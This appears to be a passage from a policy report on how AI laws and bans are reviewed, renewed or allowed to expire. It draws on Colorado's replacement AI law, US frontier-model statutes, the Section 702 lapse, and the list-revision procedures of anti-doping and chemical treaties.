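Colorado's 2024 AI law was meant to protect people from harmful decisions by AI systems and was due to start in February 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start moved to 30 June 2026, that the law drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, and that the state's Attorney General said he would not enforce it that summer. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), an official summary of the session, reports that the legislature had convened several task forces. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee's report.

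The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official page for Senate Bill 26-189, shows that the replacement bill was introduced on 1 May 2026 and became law on 14 May. It covers a narrower class of automated decision-making technology than the earlier law and no longer requires companies to carry out impact assessments. Consumers keep rights to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider an adverse decision.

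At that point the original law was still nearly seven weeks from taking effect, so the committee had no complaints, cases or compliance costs under it to examine. Its members had to rely on predictions, many of them from people who wanted less regulation. Colorado's legislators replaced most of the law without waiting for cases, whereas the European Commission cited a similar lack of cases as a reason to wait when it assessed the AI Act's bans.

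The new Colorado law may be stronger on reporting enforcement. CITI Program, a provider of compliance training, lists yearly enforcement reports from 2028 among the law's requirements. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the Attorney General has exclusive power to enforce the law and must finish writing its detailed rules before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the Attorney General also writes the yearly report, the office will be reporting on its own work, though the public will still get figures it would otherwise lack.

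### Enforcement and tests get the least scrutiny

None of the three frontier-model laws requires anyone to assess how well the state enforces it. California comes closest, with two yearly reports from 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. These figures would show how much information reached the state but not what officials did with it. For example, if 40 employees reported their companies, the Attorney General could publish that number without disclosing that none of the reports was investigated.

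New York and Illinois also require incident figures. Their agencies may add anything they consider relevant, so they could publish the number of investigations and how long each one took, but neither has to. An outside body could review enforcement, as the New York State Comptroller did when it found New York City's enforcement of its hiring law ineffective, but the frontier-model laws do not provide for such an audit.

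Large developers review the evaluation standards that are meant to constrain them. Each one writes a framework that defines the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and describes how the developer tests for them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also describe what would cause it to update the framework sooner, but it chooses those triggers.

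Letting companies revise their own frameworks is faster than legislating. A company that discovers in March that its cybersecurity test has become too easy can replace it in April, while a legislature might take years. Companies must also justify their changes publicly, which gives outsiders something to criticise. But the laws do not require a regulator to approve the changes, so a company under commercial pressure could raise its threshold just before a new model reached it. If the company then followed its revised framework, the state might have no grounds to penalise it.

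### What expires

California's SB 53 has no expiry date, and neither do the operative sections of the Illinois act. None of the ten sections listed in New York's act is on expiry. But to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state, and renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Illinois can charge a developer without a current statement $1,000 a day.

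California's law automatically dissolves one body, a consortium that is to plan a public computing cluster, once the consortium has delivered its report. The end date is sensible because the consortium has a single task, but it has no bearing on whether the duties on developers should continue.

Under all three laws, the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties, or in Illinois its wider duties, by following an equivalent federal rule, and each law has something like a trigger that ends this permission. In California and New York, the responsible office must revoke it if the federal rule stops meeting the state's conditions. For example, if a federal agency extended its reporting deadline from three days to three months, the California office would have to withdraw its approval, and developers would again have to report directly under state law. This is the strongest consequence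 of any agency check in these laws, but someone in the office still has to notice that the federal rule has changed.

A government can also end an AI policy that has no expiry clause. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, one of four governance frameworks that Kolt and colleagues compare, required certain US companies to report to the government and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president can revoke such an order at any time, so a review date offers little protection to people who rely on the order.

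### Review duties in softer rules

The other two non-EU frameworks in that comparison have looser provisions for change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and calls it a living document. NIST promises to review it regularly and to take formal public input, so here too the author is the reviewer, though outsiders can comment. China's rules on generative AI services, from August 2023, are binding but have "interim" in their title, and Kolt and colleagues expected a general AI law to replace them.

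Kolt and colleagues criticise all four frameworks, including the AI Act, for not specifying what kind of information should lead to a change, but they do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules about future evidence may not cover what actually happens. California's clause offers a middle way by requiring the Department to consider set questions, such as whether outsiders can verify a definition, without making it wait for a particular number or event.

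Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers", including the EU. These are jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have markets or rules that matter to one. As of July 2026, only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies, codes and proposals. They did not map review clauses as one of their four subjects, so their figures don't measure how common such clauses are. A ministry can usually rewrite its own guidance in a few weeks, which makes a statutory review less urgent, but it can also let the guidance become outdated without breaking any law.

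The prohibitions in these jurisdictions target what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement therefore starts only after harm occurs. A reviewer would have the same problem, because a ban on using AI to build a weapon produces no cases to review until somebody tries to build one. Testing models could provide earlier evidence, and many of these governments have set up or assigned bodies to do it, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings. If a body had tested the wrong thing, a reviewer could recommend a better test, but a developer that failed it could carry on as before unless the government also gave the body new powers.

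## Do sunset clauses make lawmakers reconsider a law?

Sunset clauses are better at making lawmakers return to a law than at making them study how it has worked. The US Congress renewed and amended one surveillance power, Section 702, several times after 2008, then let it lapse in June 2026, partly because of a quarrel over who would run the intelligence agencies. A sunset clause also means that supporters of a law have to campaign to keep it. Intelligence agencies will do this for a surveillance power. When a ban on a harmful use of AI is about to expire, the people it protects have to campaign for its renewal, while companies that oppose it only have to wait.

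### The case for an end date

When a law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to find the time and votes to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find them to repeal it. In *Temporary Legislation*, one of the leading defences of such laws, the legal scholar Gersen (2007) accepts that they have "a potential political dark side", but argues that legislatures should normally prefer them in certain fields, such as responses to newly recognised risks.

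A sunset clause forces lawmakers to look at a law again, because a minister who wants to keep it has to draft a bill, find time for it in the chamber and explain why the country still needs it. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, opposes most temporary laws, but she cites earlier supporters who expected end dates to push officials into evaluating their own programmes. Most state agencies in Texas close on a fixed date unless the legislature continues them, and most Australian federal regulations lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. Kysar objects that sunset provisions generally cover far more than the problematic policies. If so, lawmakers would spend much of their time on rules that work.

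Waiting also lets lawmakers learn. In the earlier example of a ban on cloned-voice sales calls, members of parliament in 2027 would be guessing how common such calls were and how much money people lost to them. By 2031 they could look at complaints, court cases and figures from countries without a ban. A permanent law with a review clause would produce the same evidence, but lawmakers would not have to vote on whether to keep the law.

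At renewal, members who lost the original argument can demand changes in return for their votes. This bargaining can improve a law, especially if its supporters badly want to keep it. But Ginsburg et al., who discuss smoking rules as an example, list "duplicative switching costs" among the drawbacks of temporary law. A bar might pay to adapt when a smoking rule begins and again when it ends.

### The case for lasting laws

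Kysar's main objection is that legislatures enforce their own rules. Congress writes its own procedural rules and can sidestep them when they become inconvenient, so an end date restrains members only as long as they accept it.

Much of her evidence comes from tax law. Official estimates of a tax cut's cost count only the years in the "budget window", the period that the annual budget resolution covers. For example, if a cut costs $10 billion a year and the window is ten years, a permanent cut appears to cost $100 billion and a two-year cut $20 billion. Congress can pass the two-year cut, which looks cheaper, and extend it later. Congressional staff listed 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010. At the end of 2010 Congress renewed several important ones, including lower rates on dividends and capital gains.

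Kysar also doubts that lawmakers learn much from temporary laws. They usually cannot tell in advance how long a policy should last, and when the law is due to expire, pressure from interest groups often stops them from using the information they have. The threat of expiry lets politicians extract what economists call rents. A company that depends on a temporary tax break has to keep courting the politicians who can renew it, which gives them a reason to keep the break temporary. Businesses and public bodies also struggle to plan around a law that may end.

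Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that this argument is compelling for tax but that Kysar applies it too broadly. Her budgetary point doesn't apply to bans on AI practices, because a ban costs the treasury little and a legislature gains no budgetary advantage by making it temporary. Her point about lobbying still applies, and may even be stronger for bans, because a handful of companies could profit from a lapse, while the people it harmed would be numerous and mostly unorganised.

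Kysar relaxes her rule for emergencies and experiments, so she and Gersen may be closer on AI than on tax. Lawmakers who ban a practice that barely existed three years ago are responding to a new risk, and they are partly guessing. But the ban is an experiment only if someone collects the results. A parliament that passes a five-year ban without ordering research will know little more in the fifth year than in the first.

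### Temporary laws in Israel

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) compares the theory of temporary legislation with the practice of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although scholars commonly assume legislatures keep renewing them.

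This suggests that end dates can get rid of laws, but it is weaker evidence that they make lawmakers reconsider them. A law may expire because members examined it and judged it inadequate, because the problem went away, or because nobody remembered to request an extension. Bar-Siman-Tov found a significant gap between what scholars say temporary laws do for the quality of regulation and how the Knesset uses them.

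Part of the explanation may be that legislators often choose an end date for reasons other than prompting a later review. In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) distinguish between temporary law as a regulatory tool and as a political one, and they argue against adding an end date merely to win agreement to a bill. Mickey Rosenthal, a former member of the Knesset, says in Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, an Israeli news report, that temporary provisions are easier to pass because the Finance Ministry dislikes long-term commitments. The Knesset that sat from 2015 to 2019 passed 100 temporary provisions, about 16% of its 625 laws.

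Temporary measures can also last much longer than lawmakers intended. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in scope and size until it was extremely difficult to repeal. People who receive a subsidy will organise to keep it, but those protected by a ban may not know they need it.

### Eighteen years of Section 702

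Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approves the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time, but they do not need a court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

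Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and set a new date at each renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service report *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, Congress generally changed the law through these renewals. This is good evidence for the bargaining argument. The April 2024 renewal amended the section extensively and extended it for two years.

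One of the changes put into law the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot explain the whole drop, since the FBI had procedures in place before Congress made them law. Members of both parties had also pushed for a warrant requirement for years, but no renewal had included one.

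In April 2026, a five-year extension of Section 702 failed, and Congress gave itself ten more days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew the section until 2029, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, and Congress later postponed the deadline again, to 12 June.

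By June the argument was about President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, the head of a housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the surveillance power while the choice stood, and on 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The objection to Pulte was relevant, because a surveillance power is more dangerous if the wrong person controls it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans. But the dispute did not help settle whether the 2024 changes had worked or whether the FBI should need a warrant.

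The public also had no access to the court's March 2026 order approving the programme for another year. Two leading senators asked the government to publish it within 15 days, but the government had still not done so in early December. Members of the intelligence committees may have known what was in the order, but most of the people arguing about renewal did not.

### A lapse that changed little

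Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders and instructions to companies in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme, dates the court's approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue for about nine months after the lapse. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target.

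Supporters of renewal had doubted that the transition clause would hold. Himes called the question "life-or-death", and others feared that companies would stop cooperating. Banner and Backbone reports that in November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted Congress to act soon, in case companies began to refuse. His testimony is evidence that the transition clause worked, but it doesn't show how much the country would lose if the programme actually stopped.

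The clause protected the government from an accident, but it also reduced the pressure on Congress. Section 702 remained lapsed on 4 December, nearly six months later.

By then, delay had become a bargaining tool, because both sides saw that the date of the vote could decide its result. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and were due to take control in January. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Himes urged Republicans to renew the power before January, because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". A coalition of civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders to wait for the new Congress.

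Some supporters tried to avoid a separate vote on renewal. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported on a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. To oppose renewal without a warrant requirement, members would then have had to vote against the whole defence bill. If the plan succeeded, the sunset clause would have led to months of argument but no separate vote on renewal.

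### When the expiring law is a ban

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law review article, offers an explanation for fights like this one. In its model, renewal of a temporary policy depends on whether the legislators whose votes matter most can accept the permanent policy that would return if it ended, rather than on the temporary policy itself.

When a temporary ban expires, the practice usually becomes legal again. Suppose the ban on cloned voices has halved fraud and everyone accepts the figures. The ban will still lapse if a party with enough seats to block renewal doesn't mind the calls being legal. If that party would find a return to legal cloning embarrassing, the ban would survive even if it had achieved nothing. On this model, better evidence helps only if it changes how an influential member feels about having no ban.

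In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to pass a repeal. AI companies facing an expiring ban would have the same advantage, and they could also prepare for the lapse. A company that expected the voice ban to end in December 2031 could build its product during the autumn and launch in January. Its customers and employees would then have a reason to oppose any later ban.

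A permanent ban can fail in the opposite way, by outlasting its purpose. If telephone networks could label every synthetic voice, few people would mistake a cloned voice for a real one. A ban on cloned voices might then mainly stop a shop from using the voice of an actor it had paid. But repeal might not benefit any single company enough for it to fight for the change, and few politicians would want to explain why they had voted to legalise cloned voices.

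### Four designs

A legislature can attach the deadline to a part of the law other than the ban, so that the ban is reviewed but does not expire.

| Design | If nobody acts by the deadline | Who has to campaign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban expires | The practice becomes legal | The people whom the ban protects | Opponents can win by delaying |
| Only the exceptions expire | The ban becomes stricter | The people and companies that use the exceptions | A useful exception may disappear |
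| The regulator's power to amend expires | The ban stays, and only the legislature can change it | The regulator | The details become outdated |
| The ban continues, but a missed review has a penalty | The ban stays, and the penalty applies | The reviewer | The reviewer may deliver an empty report on time |

Letting only the exceptions expire suits bans whose exceptions mostly benefit large organisations. These organisations usually have the data to show whether an exception works, and the deadline gives them a reason to disclose it. But suppose the voice ban has an exception for salespeople who have lost their speech and make calls with a copy of their own voice. They are few and probably have no lobbyist, so they could lose their jobs because a parliament ran out of time to renew the exception. Exceptions for small groups like this should be permanent.

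If a regulator's power to amend the details of a ban expires unless renewed, the legislature gains regular control over the regulator. The regulator has a strong reason to seek renewal. If the power lapses, the ban stays in force, but nobody can quickly correct its details. The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses renews by default, which is safer but means that neither the Parliament nor the Council has to think about the power.

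A penalty for a missed review directly targets delay. The Commission's late first assessment of the AI Act's bans shows that missing a deadline has little consequence when no penalty is attached, though it doesn't establish how often reviews run late. Kysar's *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) discusses laws that use end dates or penalties to prompt Congress to act.

The penalty for a late review has to fall on whoever caused the delay. Fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. Parliament could instead let an outside body take over the review, or make the minister explain the delay in the chamber every month until the report appears. American lawyers call a harsher version a "hammer", a rule in the law that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. For the voice ban, the hammer might suspend the regulator's power to grant new exemptions until it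 publishes the review. Companies waiting for exemptions would then press for the report too.

None of these penalties guarantees a good report, since an official can meet the deadline by reusing last year's figures. The law must therefore also specify what the review examines.

### Weighing a lapse against an outdated ban

The following comparison uses invented numbers. Suppose a parliament must decide whether its ban on cloned-voice sales calls should expire after five years or continue indefinitely.

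| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the ban is still useful after five years | 80% |
| Chance that a useful ban lapses by accident | 10% |
| Yearly harm without a useful ban | €200 million |
| Time needed to restore the ban after a lapse | 2 years |
| Yearly cost of keeping an outdated ban | €20 million |
| Extra time an outdated ban survives if it has no end date | 5 years |

With a sunset clause, the expected cost of an accidental lapse is 0.8 × 0.1 × €200 million × 2, or €32 million. With a permanent ban, the expected cost of keeping an outdated ban is 0.2 × €20 million × 5, or €20 million. The permanent ban's expected cost is therefore €12 million lower. This calculation understates the expected cost of the sunset clause, because it assumes that parliament would let an outdated ban end on time instead of renewing it out of habit.

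With the other inputs unchanged, the sunset costs less than the permanent ban if the chance of an accidental lapse is below 6.25%, and more if it is above.

The answer in this example depends mainly on the chance of an accidental lapse, although the other inputs matter too. If the yearly harm were €100 million instead of €200 million, the expected cost of a lapse would be €16 million and the sunset clause would be the better choice. But complaints, fraud figures and company accounts could probably narrow the estimates of harm and cost. The chance of a lapse is harder to estimate because it depends on who will control parliament in five years and what else they will be fighting about. It might be anywhere from 2% to 40%, which puts the expected cost of a lapse between €6.4 million and €128 million.

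Section 702 offers limited guidance on that number. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that the June lapse was the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed a renewal deadline for the power. It lapsed even though the president, the intelligence agencies and senior members of both parties supported renewal. A ban that protects people from nuisance calls would have far less backing of that kind, so the record of renewals is little reassurance that such a ban would be renewed.

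For bans on AI uses that could kill many people, an end date on the ban itself is hard to defend, even if the ban is likely to need changes. If a lapse would cost €20 billion a year, a hundred times the figure in the table, the sunset would be the better choice only if the chance of an accidental lapse were below 1 in 1,600, and no parliament could credibly promise that.

If a transition clause like the one in Section 702 kept the voice ban in force for a year after a missed deadline, people would go without protection for one year instead of two, and the expected cost of a lapse would fall to €16 million. But if the clause applied to every lapse, it would also keep an outdated ban in force for another year, at an expected cost of €4 million. The total would be €20 million, the same as for the permanent ban. Parliament might also feel less pressure to vote, an effect this calculation leaves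 out.

Improving the review makes more difference. If a penalty for lateness led parliament to repeal an outdated ban after two years instead of five, the expected cost of the permanent ban would fall from €20 million to €8 million. A sunset clause would then be cheaper only if the chance of an accidental lapse were below 2.5%.

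## By what criteria should a red line be added, kept, narrowed or removed?

Anyone who wants to add a ban should have to show that the practice is likely to do serious harm and that no lighter rule would deal with it, while anyone who wants to remove one should have to show that people would be no less protected without it. The AI Act has such a removal test for high-risk uses but not for banned practices, because the European Commission's conditions for Article 5 only concern additions. Sports authorities and parties to environmental treaties have revised their lists of bans for decades, and reviewers of AI bans can learn from their methods and mistakes.

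### Anti-doping: two criteria out of three

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) decides which drugs and methods most international sport forbids. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* requires a new list at least once a year. WADA can add a substance that meets any two of three criteria:

- it can improve performance;
- it is an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health;
- its use violates the "spirit of sport", a set of values described in the Code's introduction.

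A substance that can hide the use of another banned substance goes on the list without this test.

The yearly revision starts in January, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List*. WADA's expert group gathers new research, as well as intelligence from police and drug companies. WADA then circulates a draft to governments and sports bodies, and anyone else with an interest may comment. A health committee makes recommendations to WADA's Executive Committee, which approves the list in September. The list normally applies three months after publication. Athletes cannot challenge a substance's inclusion, even by arguing that the substance fails the criteria.

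By September 2021, four organisations had asked WADA to take cannabis off the list, and two more had asked for a review. WADA published the outcome in its *Summary of Major Modifications and Explanatory Notes* for the 2023 list. The expert group found compelling evidence that THC, the main psychoactive ingredient, endangers health. The evidence did not support the claim that THC improves physical performance, though the group could not exclude a psychological improvement.

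The ban therefore depended on the spirit of sport. WADA's ethics advisers thought cannabis violated it, partly for reasons of health and respect for laws. Health therefore counted twice, and laws against cannabis outside sport became a reason to ban it within sport. The three criteria leave little room for proportionality. iNADO, an association of national anti-doping organisations, wanted a broader review that considered social, policy and proportionality arguments as well as science, according to its *Outcomes of the Executive Committee Meeting* (2021).

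WADA kept cannabis on the list, but it had already narrowed the ban's effect. In 2013 it raised the THC threshold for a positive test tenfold so that fewer athletes would fail because of cannabis they had used between competitions. Positive tests fell from 400–500 a year to fewer than 100 in 2021.

WADA has no separate test for removal. In 2018 it removed glycerol, which athletes could use to mask doping. WADA explained in that year's notes that research published since 2012 had shown that glycerol had minimal effects on blood measurements. USADA's *2018 Prohibited List* explains that WADA also removed alcohol, which it had banned during competition in four sports, and let those sports' federations set their own rules.

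WADA runs a monitoring programme for substances it is unsure about. It monitored the painkiller tramadol for some years and found significant use in cycling, rugby and football. Studies that WADA funded confirmed that the drug could improve performance. WADA approved a ban in September 2022 but delayed it until January 2024 to give athletes and doctors time to prepare. An earlier ban, on the heart drug meldonium in 2016, had caught many athletes off guard and forced WADA to offer an amnesty, according to Cyclingnews' *No major changes in WADA's 2018 Prohibited List*.

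WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, no longer requires "medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience" to show that the criteria on performance and health are met. WADA need only determine that they are, after consulting the expert group. Athletes already could not challenge a listing, so their legal position hardly changes. But the old wording gave critics a standard to hold WADA to, and AI legislators should adopt a similar requirement.

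### The Stockholm Convention: screen, profile, then weigh the controls

The Stockholm Convention is a 2001 treaty on persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel across borders. Any party to the treaty may propose a chemical, as the Centre for Science and Environment's *How does the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) review chemicals?* explains. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments then reviews the chemical in three stages.

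1. The committee screens the chemical for persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and toxicity.
2. It writes a risk profile and decides whether the likely harm warrants global action. Under Article 8 of the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty does not stop a proposal at this stage.
3. It compares possible control measures, including their social and economic effects, and recommends whether to list the chemical and with what exemptions.

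The Conference of the Parties, where all member governments meet, makes the decision. In 2022 it banned PFHxS, a family of industrial chemicals, without exemptions. Its decision, reproduced in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), cites the committee's risk profile and evaluation of control measures. The process can be very slow. The committee spent ten years on one group of chlorinated paraffins before recommending a ban, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

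Governments can also depart from the committee's advice. In May 2025 they agreed to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos from 9 October 2026. The committee had recommended exemptions for seven uses, but PAN International (2025), which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, counted 22 in the final decision and pointed out that the experts had not reviewed the increase. Many requests for exemptions arrived during the meeting. Russia and Costa Rica, for example, asked to keep using chlorpyrifos on rapeseed and pineapple, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

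The treaty is stricter about how long exemptions last. Article 4, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), ends a country's exemption after five years unless the Conference extends it. To keep it, the country must submit a report justifying the continuing need. For example, parties had until 1 December 2025 to justify using a restricted chemical to make pharmaceutical products, according to InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties. The ban stays in force throughout, so the burden falls on the country seeking an exemption.

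The Stockholm Convention has no test for taking a chemical off its list. Its members came closest to reopening a ban in 2025, when they added an exemption for UV-328, a plastics additive they had banned two years earlier. Aircraft manufacturers may now use it in certain sealant tapes and adhesives. Members had never reopened a listing in this way, and many delegates insisted that it must not set a precedent.

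### The Montreal Protocol: tightening without ratification

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has separate procedures for tightening a control and adding a chemical. Its members must assess the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Any member can then propose an "adjustment", which changes how quickly countries must phase out a chemical already on the list.

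Members try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes most developing countries and most of the others. Six months after formal notification, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, without any parliament having to ratify it.

In 2007 the members of the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the main phase-out date for HCFCs, refrigerants that had replaced more damaging chemicals. The date moved from 2030 to 2020 for developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones. Controlling HFCs, a different family of refrigerants, required an amendment in 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Removing a chemical from the list would also take an amendment, and the treaty gives no criteria for doing so. Exemptions, however, have a clear test. A use must be necessary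 for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers met that test until manufacturers had developed other propellants.

An AI law could copy this division of labour. The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images depends on whether a company has adequate safeguards. Legislators could let a regulator raise the minimum safeguards as filters improve, but keep the power to lift the ban for themselves.

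### How the AI Act compares

| List | Who proposes | Who judges the evidence | Who decides | How an entry leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping | WADA's experts, after outside comments | WADA's expert group and health committee | WADA's Executive Committee | WADA drops it from the yearly list; no separate test |
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | Review committee | Conference of the Parties | Amendment; no test |
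| Montreal Protocol | Any party | Assessment panels | The parties together | Amendment; no test |
| AI Act, banned practices | Commission | Commission | Parliament and Council | New law; no test |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Commission | Commission | Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Two-part test in Article 7(3) |

Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, is the only list with an explicit test for removing an entry. The test covers both the risk a use still poses and the overall level of protection. A test like this is more important for Article 5, which lists banned uses, because a ban restricts companies far more than the high-risk duties do.

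The Commission's approach to evidence is also narrower than Stockholm's. When it searched incident reports for gaps in the list, it excluded hypothetical cases and kept those in which damage had occurred or was reasonably likely. This works for fake nudes, which leave thousands of victims, but not for an AI system that could help someone release a pathogen, because the first recorded incident might be a catastrophe.

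### A procedure for AI bans

Changes in technology can create a need for new bans, leave people unsure whether an old ban applies, make a ban too broad or too narrow, or make it obsolete. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, takes these four problems from earlier legal scholarship. Each problem calls for a different decision, and different people should have to justify each decision.

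| Decision | Who makes the case | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Add a ban | Whoever proposes it | Serious harm is likely or a right is at stake, existing law leaves a gap, and a lighter rule would not close it |
| Keep a ban | Nobody, unless someone challenges it | |
| Narrow a ban | Whoever wants the exception | The use meets a real need and has no workable alternative |
| Remove a ban | Whoever wants it gone | The original reason no longer holds, and people would be no worse protected |

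A reviewer would start with a quick screen, as the Stockholm committee does, to check whether the proposal describes a definite practice and whether a current ban already covers it. If the proposal passes, the reviewer would assess how severe the harm is, how many people it could reach, whether they could avoid it and whether anyone could undo it. The reviewer would then compare a ban with lighter measures. WADA's cannabis decision is a reason to keep these questions separate, so that one harm is not counted under two of them.

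The strength of evidence required for a ban should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a ban would cost €50 million a year in lost products, and would prevent €1 billion of damage a year if the fears about the practice are right. The ban is worth having if the chance that they are right is above 5%. If it would prevent €100 billion of damage, that threshold falls to 0.05%. A reviewer could therefore reasonably require detailed case records before banning a sales technique, but act on credible laboratory tests for a system that might help build a weapon.

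Campaigners could exploit this rule by naming a disaster large enough to make almost any ban look worthwhile. A proposal based on future harm should therefore explain how the harm would come about and what evidence would count against it. Otherwise, nobody could show that the ban was a mistake.

Companies usually hold the best data on their own products, so the reviewer should be able to request those data once a proposal has passed the screen. The reviewer should not treat a refusal as evidence that the product is safe. A ban that works eliminates the harm that justified it, so a company could use the absence of victims to argue that the ban is unnecessary. To meet the test for removal, the company would need evidence from somewhere the practice is legal, or from a supervised trial.

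The reviewer should also publish a reason for each decision. WADA explains many of its changes in a sentence or two, and the Commission received few enough proposals for new bans that it could do the same. However, publishing reasons can't force anyone to act. Members of the Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, agree that chrysotile asbestos meets all the criteria for its list, but they haven't listed it because they decide by consensus and some governments object.

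### Companion and therapy chatbots

The Commission's 2026 assessment flagged AI companions and self-help chatbots for monitoring. Companions simulate a friend or partner, while self-help chatbots offer emotional support, often without claiming to treat an illness. Respondents to the public consultation raised them in connection with both the bans and the high-risk list.

"Ban companion chatbots" would fail the screen, because it could cover a talking character in a video game. The reviewer would need narrower proposals, such as these:

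- a ban on AI therapy for adults unless a licensed professional is in charge;
- a ban on companions that simulate romance with children;
- a ban on companions that use guilt or feigned distress to stop a user from leaving.

The proposed ban on guilt and feigned distress may be unnecessary. The European Commission thinks the most harmful chatbots could already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The reviewer could refer such a product to an enforcement authority and return to the proposal if the case failed. It is harder to tell whether existing rules cover AI therapy. Software marketed as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device subject to strict rules, but similar software sold as a wellbeing tool may escape them. Romantic companions for children could breach the existing ban on exploiting people's age, but only if the ban's requirement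 of significant harm is met.

The evidence is thin. The Commission describes the risk to users' mental health but gives no figures for how often harm occurs. American parents have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the chatbots. These allegations are serious enough to pass the screen, but even if the courts uphold them, they won't establish how common such harm is. The reviewer could ask the companies for anonymised records of how their chatbots respond to users who mention suicide, and commission studies of both benefits and harm.

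One lighter measure is the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system, which the Commission expects to reduce some of the risk. Disclosure would help someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a human counsellor, but someone who has deliberately downloaded an AI girlfriend already knows it is an AI. High-risk duties might do more, but the Commission says most self-help chatbots fit none of the high-risk uses now listed. They probably don't fit any of the eight areas either. If so, making them high-risk would take a new law, just as a ban would, so the milder option would be no quicker.

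Now suppose excellent studies find that, of 100,000 adults who use a self-help chatbot for a year, 20,000 recover sooner than they otherwise would, and 20 come to grave harm they would otherwise have avoided. (These numbers are invented.) A legislator who adds up the benefits and harms might allow the product with safeguards. Another might think the state should not permit a product that predictably does grave harm to a few people so that many can recover sooner. More research could correct the figures but could not settle this disagreement.

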